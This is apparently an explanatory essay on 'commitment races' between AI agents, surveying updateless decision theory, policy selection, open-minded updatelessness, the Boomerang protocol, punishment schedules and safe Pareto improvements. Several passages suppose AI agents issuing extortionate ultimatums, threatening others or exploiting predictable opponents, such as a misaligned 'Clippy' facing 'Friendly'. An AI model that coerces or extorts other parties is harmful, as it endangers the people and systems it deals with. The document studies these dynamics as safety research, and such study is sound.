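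The first player might honestly think that the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for the other. Agreeing to that would reward it for thinking so, but agreeing to 11 and 10 would not, because the first player would get less than the 12 it could have had under the other's idea of fairness. Both would still do better than with 8. Yudkowsky's rule is that a player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain it considers fair. Each player can prepare a list of such bargains, each worse for both players than the one before. They should be able to find one they both accept unless either player's idea of fairness is very skewed.

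In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should get what the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks that each should get $5, and B thinks that B should get $6 and A $4, then A gets $4 and B gets $5. Only $1 is wasted and no deal fails. B does as well as it would against random refusal, and A does better. But a player's idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, and other commenters pointed out that a player could lower the other's share without lowering its own, out of spite or as a threat. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player that asks for too much also loses something itself.

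DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that everyone would agree to bargain in steps this way. Suppose an AI called Clippy, whose values differ from ours, meets an aligned AI called Friendly. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down in an ordinary confrontation, and doesn't think a conflict would harm it much. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst outcome is no longer possible and so may demand more. Clippy therefore stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. But to make the promise credible, Friendly would have to show what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but notes that this needs a separate argument.

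All these proposals start from some idea of what is fair. An equal split is the obvious choice when interchangeable players are dividing dollars, but most conflicts have no such obvious answer. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten changes none of its choices, so the payoffs alone don't show what would count as an equal gain for two agents. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his post and asks readers to assume a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which set out to formalise and generalise the idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The fair set is part of the player's description, so two players can have different ones.

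### Would capable agents come to agree?

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the prisoner's dilemma. He developed his timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who know all about each other must defect when they play only once. He recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets $9 and the other gets $1, especially if the winner is supposed to be the agent with less computing power.

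DiGiovanni thinks the comparison is weak. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players want to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and they only need a way to make cooperation conditional. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes. Agents that can read each other's programs can solve the first problem, but this ability doesn't determine whether they should split $10 equally or six to four. Yudkowsky's own four-round example contains both problems, since players who cooperate can get 12 each or 14 and 9.

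According to DiGiovanni, committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the whole problem only if virtually all agents capable enough to face high-stakes bargaining will adopt the same policy, or if the other agent will choose its policy as a best response to one's own. DiGiovanni finds neither assumption plausible. A doesn't adjust its policy to B's, to keep B from exploiting it, and B may reason the same way. B may also expect many agents to comply with its demand as long as nothing they do can change it.

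Martín Soto made a related objection in reply to Yudkowsky. A's policy is meant to give B a reason to ask for only $5, but B can adopt a policy that gives A a reason to change its idea of fairness. B punishes A more the further A's idea of B's fair share falls below B's own. For example, B might walk away half the time from any agent that doesn't accept $6 as B's fair share. If both keep their standards, A expects about $1.67 and B about $2.50. If A gave up its standard, it would get $4. So A does better to keep its policy if B will adjust to it, and worse otherwise.

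Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play this way. He compared it to a game in which each player picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher level gets $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent insisted on playing the game of levels, he would refuse any offer of less than $9, whatever level it picked.

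Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like this, but asked why most of them would. Soto argued that the principle that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and that agents might disagree about it just as they disagree about $5 and $6. A young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will best-respond, and it would then want to be stubborn. Yudkowsky had said it would be too bad for the opponent if it got nothing, and Soto replied that the agent would also lose the $1 it could have had.

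Soto's argument seems stronger here. Yudkowsky shows that an agent can refuse to reward early commitment, and that it will do well if others know this and best-respond, but he doesn't show that agents with different histories will settle on the same standard. DiGiovanni gives several reasons why they might not. Agents may have to make high-stakes decisions before they become extremely capable. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently, or find different evidence about each other important. And how well a bargaining method works depends on the opponents one expects to meet, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods.

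Greater intelligence might not make it easier for agents to reach efficient agreements. In a discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto noted that an AI that gets better at Go can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks that reaching efficient agreements is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. They may eventually coordinate easily if we also assume that the first ability grows much faster than the second.

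Demands like $9 might still be uncommon. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. But AIs could have very different values from people's, and some might find the chance of exploiting others worth the risk of conflict. Kokotajlo also says that brinkmanship becomes a bad strategy for an agent that expects to meet many others with defences against exploitation. Both arguments depend on what agents believe about one another when they choose a policy, and in a commitment race they may choose it while they still know very little.

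Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of a single game into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought it just as plausible that all agents would try to win the race as cleverly as they could, or that they would end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky replied that he did see "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had described properties that a solution would need, which ruled out some proposals he considered naive, but he had no good way to derive the solution from first principles.

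## The view that agents should act on a policy chosen before they learned about each other

Updatelessness seems to supply the general theory that Yudkowsky lacked. When an updateless agent meets a committed opponent, it follows the policy that would have looked best before it knew anything about that opponent. If that policy is to refuse greedy demands, because refusing would have deterred them, the agent refuses now. It doesn't need to have committed beforehand, so it seems to have no reason to hurry.

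A commenter on Kokotajlo's post expressed this hope, comparing UDT to an ability to travel back in logical time. An agent facing blackmail works out what it would have committed to if it had considered such a situation beforehand with its current intelligence, and then does that. The commenter pictured the agent's life as a tree that branches wherever an observation or decision could have gone differently. Planning for the whole tree in advance would be too much work, so the agent waits to see which branch it is on, and only then works out what the best plan for the whole tree would have it do there.

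### How much should the earlier self know?

Kokotajlo replied that the hypothetical is hard to specify. The intelligence an agent has now includes what it has learned, such as that this kind of threat happens and how often. Suppose B finds that A is committed to $9. If B's imagined earlier self already knows that A will name $9 whatever B does, it gains nothing by planning to refuse, so it plans to name $1, and anyone who foresees this can bully B. If the earlier self knows too little, it may plan to refuse everyone without considering that some opponents will never back down, and B gets nothing from those opponents. Kokotajlo had heard of various ways to decide what the earlier self should know, and as far as he could recall, each had failed in its own way.

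If an agent has to forget a coin toss, it is fairly clear that the knowledge to remove is how the coin landed. Mathematical knowledge is harder to remove because so much else depends on it. *Operationalizing FDT*, which tries to make functional decision theory precise, runs into this problem when it tries to infer from an agent's probabilities which logical facts depend on which. That only works for facts the agent doesn't know yet, so the agent needs a way to forget facts it already knows or to rewind to before it learned them. The post mentions restoring a saved past state or erasing some of the agent's logical arguments, but it makes no specific proposal.

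### Agent simulates predictor

An agent can also lose its advantage just by computing, without observing anything. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem called agent simulates predictor, which is the version of Newcomb's problem with the weak predictor that Nesov regarded as a rock. According to *Example decision theory problem* (2011), it shows how agents with lots of computing power sometimes fare worse.

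*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal cases, the second of which comes from Slepnev. In both, the agent and the predictor reason by searching for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that some choice earns the best outcome, $1,001,000, then tries lower outcomes in turn, as the UDT agent did against the human. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone. One party has more computing power, so it can search longer proofs. The other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first party's axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

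The agent does well when its axioms are stronger than the predictor's. It can't run the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor makes no mistakes and has time to trace everything the agent does. So it can prove that the predictor will fill the second box if and only if the agent takes that box alone. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000. It finds a proof that taking only the second box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes only that box, which the predictor has filled.

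Now suppose that the agent has more computing power and the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can run the predictor's whole search, so it can prove whether the second box is full. It takes both boxes in either case, because the best outcome it can prove is $1,001,000 from taking both if the second box is full, and $1,000 from taking both if it is empty. The predictor can't run the agent's much longer search, but it can still prove that the agent takes both boxes either way. It therefore leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

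A commenter suggested a possible defense of this agent. Its axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it has no good reason to trust the prediction and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent could prove it would get nothing by taking one box, even though agents that predictably take one box get $1,000,000.

The powerful agent has put its decision logically after the prediction and then best-responds to it. The same thing happens in the stupid winner paradox, but here the predictor isn't competing with the agent for the money.

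### Choosing a policy early and acting on it late

The agent would do better if it settled how to respond to the prediction before computing it. An agent that bases its choice on everything its logical inductor has worked out can't do this. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows a binary digit that its predictor doesn't. When the digit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, but only if the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever the digit is 0. An agent that knows the digit is 0 has no reason to pass up the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never gets the reward. With a reward of $100, for example, this agent averages $10, while a policy of taking $5 when the digit is 0 and $10 when it is 1 would average $57.50.

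*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) proposed a remedy that uses the same inductor at two stages. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses its rough probabilities to estimate how well various policies would do. Each policy is a program that takes a later state of the inductor and returns an action. The agent picks the policy that looks best, runs the inductor for much longer, and takes the action the policy returns. It can therefore use everything it learns in the longer run, but only in the way the policy already specified.

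In agent simulates predictor, suppose the predictor can think for longer than the agent can in its early stage, but not for as long as the agent can in its later stage. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent has picked. At the early stage, the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it can tell that the prediction will depend on its policy, so it picks a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, which earns it about $1,000,050 on average.

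The same method handles Nesov's problem when a digit of pi replaces the coin. If the early stage is too short to compute the digit, a policy of paying looks worthwhile, and the agent pays even after it later computes the digit and finds it unfavorable.

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives little insight into the underlying problem. He also noted that the agent is stuck with the policy it picked, unless that policy happens to look for better ones, and that the agent is updateless only about what it computes after the early stage. Full logical updatelessness has been harder to achieve. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that was meant to be updateless about the results of computations but turned out to be updateless about which logical theory holds. *Doubts about Updatelessness* records a growing suspicion that full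 logical updatelessness may be unachievable.

### The race inside one mind

Policy selection does not specify how long the early stage should last. It has to be long enough for the agent to form sensible beliefs but end before the agent computes the facts it should be updateless about. Demski offered no principled way to find this point. To handle a digit of pi that is easier to compute, the agent has to pick its policy sooner, when it still takes seriously some wild possibilities that a little more computation would rule out.

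An agent may have a comfortable gap between these two limits when it faces a single predictor, but perhaps not when it faces another agent that selects its policy in the same way. Suppose A and B play the demand game, and A picks its policy after a thousand steps and B after a million. By then B's inductor may have forecast that A will name $9 whatever B does, in which case the best policy B can find is to name $1. B would have done better to pick after a hundred steps and leave A to forecast B's policy, but then A would have a reason to pick after ten.

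The commitment race recurs here, with each agent deciding which of its own successive states should choose its policy. The earliest state has the strongest bargaining position but the worst judgement. Demski wrote in 2017 that he expected the game theory between such agents to shift dramatically if they picked their policies at different stages. For the prisoner's dilemma, he guessed that each agent might cooperate slightly more often than it expected the other to. He noted that this wouldn't be an equilibrium, because each would gain by cooperating a little less.

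One reader of Demski's post suggested adding another stage, in which a very early state could decide how to use a fairly early state, which would decide how to use the late one. Soto, who had tried something similar with Demski, replied that more stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also give a very ignorant state more chances to make silly decisions. Soto thinks no general solution can exist, because an agent may pick its policy before it has updated on enough information or after it has updated on too much. To find the right point, the agent would already have to know what it wants to update on, which takes a lot of thought or a lucky starting point.

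### Soto's trade-off

In a 2024 post on updatelessness, Soto generalised this to every piece of information an agent might acquire. Letting its actions depend on the information helps the agent in some situations and lets other agents exploit it in different ones. Computing a digit of pi may help with mathematics, but the agent then loses the benefit of Nesov's bet. If the agent could foresee that only a quiz host would ever ask about the digit, it could commit to computing the digit for the quiz and forgetting it straight afterwards. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee all the situations in which a fact will matter.

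In Chicken, for example, driver A can follow a policy of going straight only if driver B swerves, or a policy of going straight regardless. Under the payoffs given earlier, how well A does depends on what kind of driver B is.

| | B predicts A and best-responds | B goes straight whatever A does |
|---|---|---|
| **A's move depends on B's** | 2 | 2 |
| **A always goes straight** | 7 | 0 |

If A gives probability *p* to the first kind of driver, always going straight is worth 7*p* on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. An updateless A with a *p* of 40% will therefore ignore B's move, and one with a *p* of 20% will respond to it. Neither is reasoning badly, but if A and B both start with a *p* of 40% for each other, both go straight and crash.

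Soto argues that B could still exploit A if A learned everything first and decided afterwards which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything A had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what A had learned, A would be updateless. Soto concludes that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its prior beliefs, when to let its actions depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and they have to choose before they have investigated whether learning more is safe.

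Yudkowsky objected to the idea of an updateless agent that is afraid of information. On his understanding, an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it would need to avoid learning something only if another agent punished it for having learned it, even though doing so left the punisher worse off. In the example above, A can watch B and still go straight.

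Soto agreed, and admitted caricaturing updateless agents as scared of learning so that the post would be easier to follow. But A still has to choose in advance whether to let B's move affect its own, and its prior may lead it to choose wrongly. Another commenter thought software could avoid this problem by treating any reluctance to learn as a bug to fix, because an agent can always do what it would have done without the information. Soto replied that this choice might be the mistake. Soto's argument is stronger where the race is concerned. Yudkowsky shows that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid the facts, but the agents in the example crash because of the policies they chose beforehand, and they would crash even if each knew exactly what the other was going to do.

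How much this matters in practice depends on which priors agents start with. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, has unpublished results in which updateless policies do well in the long run, assuming that not too much information would be harmful to learn. Soto also thinks most deliberation is probably safe, but compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds. Such an agent may win a lot where its prior is right, while agents that update more cautiously survive longer, unless others exploit them until they have little left. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

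### Updating on computations but not on observations

One commenter on Soto's post proposed a simple compromise in which an agent is updateless about observations but updates fully on the results of computation. Such an agent pays the driver in the desert, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses out when a bet like Nesov's depends on a digit of pi, but the commenter expected such bets to be rare. If they did come up, the agent could bind itself in some other way, such as by building another agent to act for it.

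One of Soto's two objections was that no sharp line separates computation from observation, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Soto allowed that this might not matter in practice. The commenter didn't see the difficulty, because a program with a defined input channel can treat whatever arrives through it as observation and the rest as computation. That seems a fair reply for a single program, but mutual prediction mixes observation and computation. B receives A's source code as an observation and then computes that A will name $9.

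Soto's more serious objection was that other agents may not accept the same restraint. The arrangement would work well if every agent updated on its computations and none exploited the others for doing so. But an agent that expects others to update on what they compute can gain by committing before it computes anything itself. Soto thought it conceivable but not very likely that all superintelligences would forgo this advantage, since they might start with quite different priors and make some commitments before their beliefs converged. An agent could not solve the problem by binding itself in some other way, because it would have to make that decision while it still knew very little.

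The commenter accepted losing some value in return for a decision theory that behaves sensibly, but the loss may be larger than that suggests. The agent that writes 1 against a human's 9 is already updateless about its observations, and so is the proof-searching agent that gets $1,000 in the agent simulates predictor problem. An agent built on this compromise would never rush into a foolish commitment, but it would give in to anyone who did, if it could compute their decision.

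### Revising the policy as new possibilities come to mind

The other compromise addresses a different weakness of early commitments. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) point out that an agent may never have thought of a possibility, like someone playing a board game without knowing one of the rules. The earlier an agent commits, the more possibilities it is likely to have missed. A closed-mindedly updateless agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it, while an open-mindedly updateless agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. From then on, it follows the policy that would have looked best with that prior.

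One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She assumes the predictor will best-respond, so she plans to go straight whatever happens. Then the predictor goes straight, and she realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and do this regardless of her policy. If she is closed-minded, she goes straight as planned and may crash. If she is open-minded, she works out the probability *p* that she should have assigned to meeting a crazy predictor. Always going straight is worth −10*p*, while swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above one in ten.

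This differs from updating on what she has seen. Suppose Alice decides 5% would have been the right figure. Going straight is then worth −0.5, better than −1, so she goes straight and crashes. She does so even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her choice and swerved.

Other agents can also exploit open-mindedness. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can go straight to make her think of them. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a version of open-mindedness in which the agent keeps its old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but this agent crashes into any predictor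 that really is crazy. They prefer the version that can sometimes be exploited.

In the discussion of the 2023 proposal, someone suggested that Alice could set aside some probability from the start for possibilities she hasn't thought of. The proposers agreed that she should, and that this could reduce the risk of bad commitments. But doing so doesn't settle what she should do once she has a specific new possibility in mind.

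Agents that follow the proposal could still have a reason to join the race. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may prefer to become closed-minded if others find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, since that would make it a more effective commitment. They left this problem for later work, along with how to handle logical uncertainty, which is central when agents compute each other's choices. Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to look for partial commitments that seem safe given what we know now, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A defender of the proposal answered that an agent with specific reasons to think open-mindedness harmful can take them into account, and that expecting harm without such reasons would be arbitrary.

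### Work since 2024

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) argues that a fixed prior causes trouble even when the agent has thought of every possibility. Suppose the predictor in Nesov's problem comes back every week and asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using the original coin toss. An updateless agent pays every week forever, for the sake of a world it has long known does not exist. A broad prior will also include some very strange worlds. Demski imagines one run by lizards who richly reward agents for updating in every other world. If an agent on Earth gives the lizard world enough weight, it will refuse to pay in Nesov's problem for the sake of the lizards' reward.

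He therefore considered a requirement he called Eventual Learning. The agent is updateless with respect to a prior that lags behind its current beliefs but keeps moving forward, so that it eventually accepts any given fact. Demski didn't fully endorse this as a rule of rationality. Eventual Learning goes further than the 2023 proposal. One of that proposal's authors explained in a comment on Demski's essay that its agent revises its prior only when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders how to set priors. In a commitment race, an agent that satisfied Eventual Learning could refuse a $9 demand for a while, but an opponent patient enough to keep repeating the demand could expect it to give in eventually.

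Demski also answered the standard objection that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. He replied that no one had proved that updateless agents would keep their own design either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. His other reply doesn't depend on such theorems. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use their own prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is right and act on it rather than keep averaging the two. Demski thinks any agent that is still working out which prior to endorse is in the same position.

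LessWrong's topic page on open-minded updatelessness, which Demski last edited in May 2026, lists one further post, his own *Geometric UDT* (2025), which contains his first concrete proposal. In the post's example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon be able to find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that humans also want whatever they value to fill the world where they would have valued the other thing. Making whatever humans turn out to value is then worth 95 on average, while making rainbows in both worlds is worth 100, so an updateless AI makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

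In Demski's proposal, the two hypotheses bargain over the policy. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise it follows the Nash solution, measuring each hypothesis's gain relative to that fallback. Making only rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the AI can't choose that policy. One commenter thought making only rainbows was the right answer, since by assumption it doesn't matter which world the AI is in. Demski agreed if the even split describes what humans want, but not if it describes their uncertainty about what they want. He also acknowledged that the method fails when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because neither can gain without the other losing.

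A weakness similar to this last one arises in the commitment race. In the Chicken example with two kinds of driver, one hypothesis is that B predicts A and best-responds, and the other is that B goes straight regardless. An updating A gets 2 under either hypothesis. To deter the predicting driver, A would have to go straight often enough when B goes straight, and any such policy gives A less than 2 if B is stubborn. A gains nothing under the stubborn-driver hypothesis to make up for this loss, so this game alone leaves no room for a bargain between the two hypotheses. Demski noticed the same problem in Nesov's bet, where the branch that receives the $10,000 has nothing to offer the branch that pays, and he suggested that paying might still form part of a larger bargain covering many situations. Without such a bargain, A falls back on updating, and it swerves both for drivers who would never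 have backed down and for those who went straight only because they had predicted that A would swerve.

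## The view that the race is real but can be made safe

Other theorists accept that agents have reasons to commit early and try to make early commitments less dangerous. In their proposals, an agent commits to a few things at first and decides the rest once it knows more. Committing to less limits the mistakes it can lock in, but an opponent that can predict the agent may exploit whatever it leaves open.

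### Agreeing in advance on how to bargain

Agents in a race may fix their demands before they understand what they are dividing or how much harm a fight would do. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that an agent instead commit to a procedure for bargaining later. When the agent meets a bargaining partner, the two would follow some protocol to reach a shared model of the world, based on what they know by then, and apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's to it.

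This spares A and B from guessing at the facts, but they still have to choose a bargaining solution early. If A chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, they could clash like Kokotajlo's two AIs, even if they agreed about every fact. The commenter acknowledged this problem.

Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but wondered about otherwise cooperative agents that don't want to agree on a model of the world. Other commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe. The commenter then added an escape clause under which the agent would follow the protocol unless its counterpart gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", which would generate and examine arguments. Like open-minded updatelessness, this would let the agent respond to possibilities it had missed.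 Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided that the module was neither a bully nor a coward. If the module simply looked for the best outcome given its current beliefs, an opponent could give it a convincing reason to yield just by committing to $9.

Another commenter proposed adding exceptions to commitments in general, such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X". The agent wouldn't have to think of X beforehand, as long as agents with that commitment could predict how it would react on learning of them. Kokotajlo replied that a commitment with exceptions is still a commitment, and that finding the right exceptions could take a very long time. Meanwhile, the agent might realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it commits to, and a best-responder would then make an exception for them. An agent therefore has a reason to choose its exceptions before it learns whom they will benefit,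 so it is still in a commitment race.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Each could instead promise to back down if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, but each may then expect the other to exploit this promise by demanding more. In the demand game, suppose A commits to $6 but will take whatever is left if B has committed to more than $4. If B can predict this, B commits to $9 and A takes $1. The exception makes A a best-responder again. B can exploit the exception without seeing anything A does, so the problem is the same in logical time.

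### Putting off thoughts about opponents

Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could avoid having to choose between thinking too little and learning too much by postponing only the dangerous subjects. Its one early commitment would be not to think in detail about bargaining, and especially about what hostile agents are likely to commit to, until it had found and adopted bargaining strategies with very good properties. A could then study mathematics or physics for a million steps without discovering that B will name $9.

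This suits logical time better than a simple pause, because A learns a lot without becoming logically later than B's demand. But B can still predict A. A commenter suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing away their steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is also a kind of commitment: the driver commits to acting on prior beliefs, hoping the other driver will see this and adapt. If both drivers do this and both think the other will probably swerve, they crash.

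A also has to stop deferring at some point. If B has deferred too and arrived at different principles, they may clash just as they would have without deferring, so deferral helps most if longer reflection leads agents to similar conclusions. The restriction may be hard to keep, because A has to imagine the agents it might bargain with in order to look for good bargaining strategies, and it has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before finishing it.

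People designing AIs can defer as well. One commenter favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AIs, while putting safeguards against failed bargains in place before it's too late. Kokotajlo agreed that the choice should wait. Dai was less hopeful, because AIs that learn from people or defer to them might bargain no better than people, many of whom give in even to empty threats. Kokotajlo accepted this for AIs that defer to people, but thought that AIs that learn from people could in principle surpass them.

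### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol gives agents time to take back a hasty commitment, as if a steering wheel thrown from a car flew back to the driver. It requires a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. It works as follows:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, which will become binding after a fixed period. The agent can't shorten the period, since agents would then race to end it.
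2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. It sends the registry a scrambled version of the decision, which nobody can read but which the agent can't later change.
3. Anyone who learns the decision before the period ends may cancel the commitment. This discourages the agent from telling its opponent that it will never back down.
4. If one agent's period ends later than another's, the later agent may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's. The earlier agent can't do the same.
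5. After the period ends, the agent reveals its decision, and the registry makes the commitment binding or drops it.

Suppose the period is one minute and A commits to going straight. One second later, before noticing A's commitment, B does the same. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Here, B has most of a minute to notice A's commitment and submit a decision to withdraw its own if A doesn't withdraw. A keeps its commitment and B swerves.

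A further rule lets them improve on this result. In the protocol's example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, the driver who swerves loses 20, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. B can offer a deal in which both cars stop, B publicly admits that A is braver, and B pays A 1. B lets A's decision depend on whether B carries out the deal, so A can safely give up its commitment. A then gets 11 instead of 10, and B loses 1 instead of 20.

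Agents have to agree early to use the registry, and they still race to publish. The protocol keeps this one race so that speed stops mattering afterwards. Going first is still an advantage, but the second agent has a chance to yield. It might refuse, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by publicly instructing a trusted proxy to submit its decision.

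The delay is much less effective if B can simulate A, because B can then see what A will decide without reading the scrambled message. If A is never going to withdraw, B knows this from the first second. B might persuade the registry to cancel A's commitment, but A would still be disposed to go straight. A therefore has a reason to decide, before it thinks about B, that it will never withdraw, and the race becomes a race to make that decision.

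A counterpart with little computing power causes the opposite problem. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined one that simulates an agent for only 100 steps. If the agent realises on step 101 that it has made a mistake, the counterpart never finds out. The delay thus works for agents that learn about each other from a shared record, but not for those that simulate each other.

### Punishment that grows with the overlap

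*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a method for agents that simulate each other. Each side commits before it looks, and the method also specifies what both should do if their commitments clash. In the paper's example, each side claims 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a two-point overlap in their claims results in the loss of 6% of the pie.

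Under the same rule, if both sides claim *d* percent and *d* is above 50, each gets a share *x* that satisfies *x* = (100 − *d*) − (*d* − *x*)/2, which simplifies to *x* = 200 − 3*d*. Claims of 55% leave each side with 35%, claims of 60% leave 20%, and claims of two-thirds leave nothing. A small misjudgement therefore loses each side fairly little, whereas in the demand game any overlap leaves both players with nothing.

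The extra half point of punishment discourages gambling. Suppose the first side claims 70% and the second claims 51%. If the second side destroyed only what exceeded 49%, the first would still have 49%, as much as it could have got with a smaller claim, so it would lose nothing by claiming 70% in the hope that the other side would give in. If both sides apply the full rule, the first ends up with 28% and the second with 9%.

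Each side must choose its claim and its schedule of punishments early, but can learn about the other afterwards. The proposal's author expected superintelligences to guess each other's claims well. On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The author's doubt was that agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately while deciding what to commit to, which is also a weakness of deferral.

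The flaw the author reported three days later involves "a rock with an ultimatum", an agent that commits without knowing how others will respond. A could add an exception to its plan and yield to any agent that issued its ultimatum before it could learn of the exception. Yielding to such an agent gets A a little instead of a costly fight, and it seems not to encourage ultimatums, because the exception excludes any agent it could have encouraged. Every agent then has a reason to add the exception, so an agent does best by blindly committing to a large share, as long as it doesn't know that this strategy wins.

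A commenter replied that refusing a rock punishes whoever decided to become one. If most rocks turn out to be former greedy agents that hid their origins, other players will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be right, but noted that refusal could deter a simple agent only if that agent could anticipate it without simulating the refuser. Perhaps it can do so if complex agents make decisions using simpler reasoning that others can imagine.

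This reply weakens the case for the exception. The human who writes 9 against a superintelligence can't simulate it either, but still guesses that it will yield. If A yields to everyone who guessed this without inspecting A, it rewards guessing. To avoid this, A would have to distinguish agents that guessed from agents that had no idea what A would do, and the value of trying depends on the mix of agents it expects to meet.

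### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining goes. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Agents only have to agree on a less harmful way to settle a clash, without finding out who would have won a commitment race or agreeing on a fair share.

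Suppose A and B each make a claim on a territory worth $10. If their claims clash, they fight a war that each has an even chance of winning and that costs each of them $4, so each expects $5 − $4 = $1. They could agree beforehand to settle any clash by tossing a coin for the territory, which would be worth $5 to each. If they make the same claims as before, the agreement saves each of them $4 when the claims clash and changes nothing when they are compatible.

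Agents that use an SPI of this kind have to make the same claims as they would if disagreement still led to war. If B demands $6, A does better to accept $4 when the alternative is war, but to refuse when the alternative is a coin toss. B would then expect $5 where it could have had $6, so it would regret agreeing to the toss.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Before anyone threatens an AI, its designers give it an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event. The AI gives in to threats against this goal about as readily as to threats against its original goals. If threats against the new goal are slightly easier to carry out, an extortionist will prefer to make those. The extortionist still gains about as much when the AI gives in, but if the AI refuses, carrying out the threat doesn't harm the original goals.

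### Playing Chicken on paper

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study "token games", in which players commit to act on the result of a game and then play it on paper. In one example, A and B play Chicken, but B can also concede. Conceding gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0 whatever A does, so B always does better by swerving.

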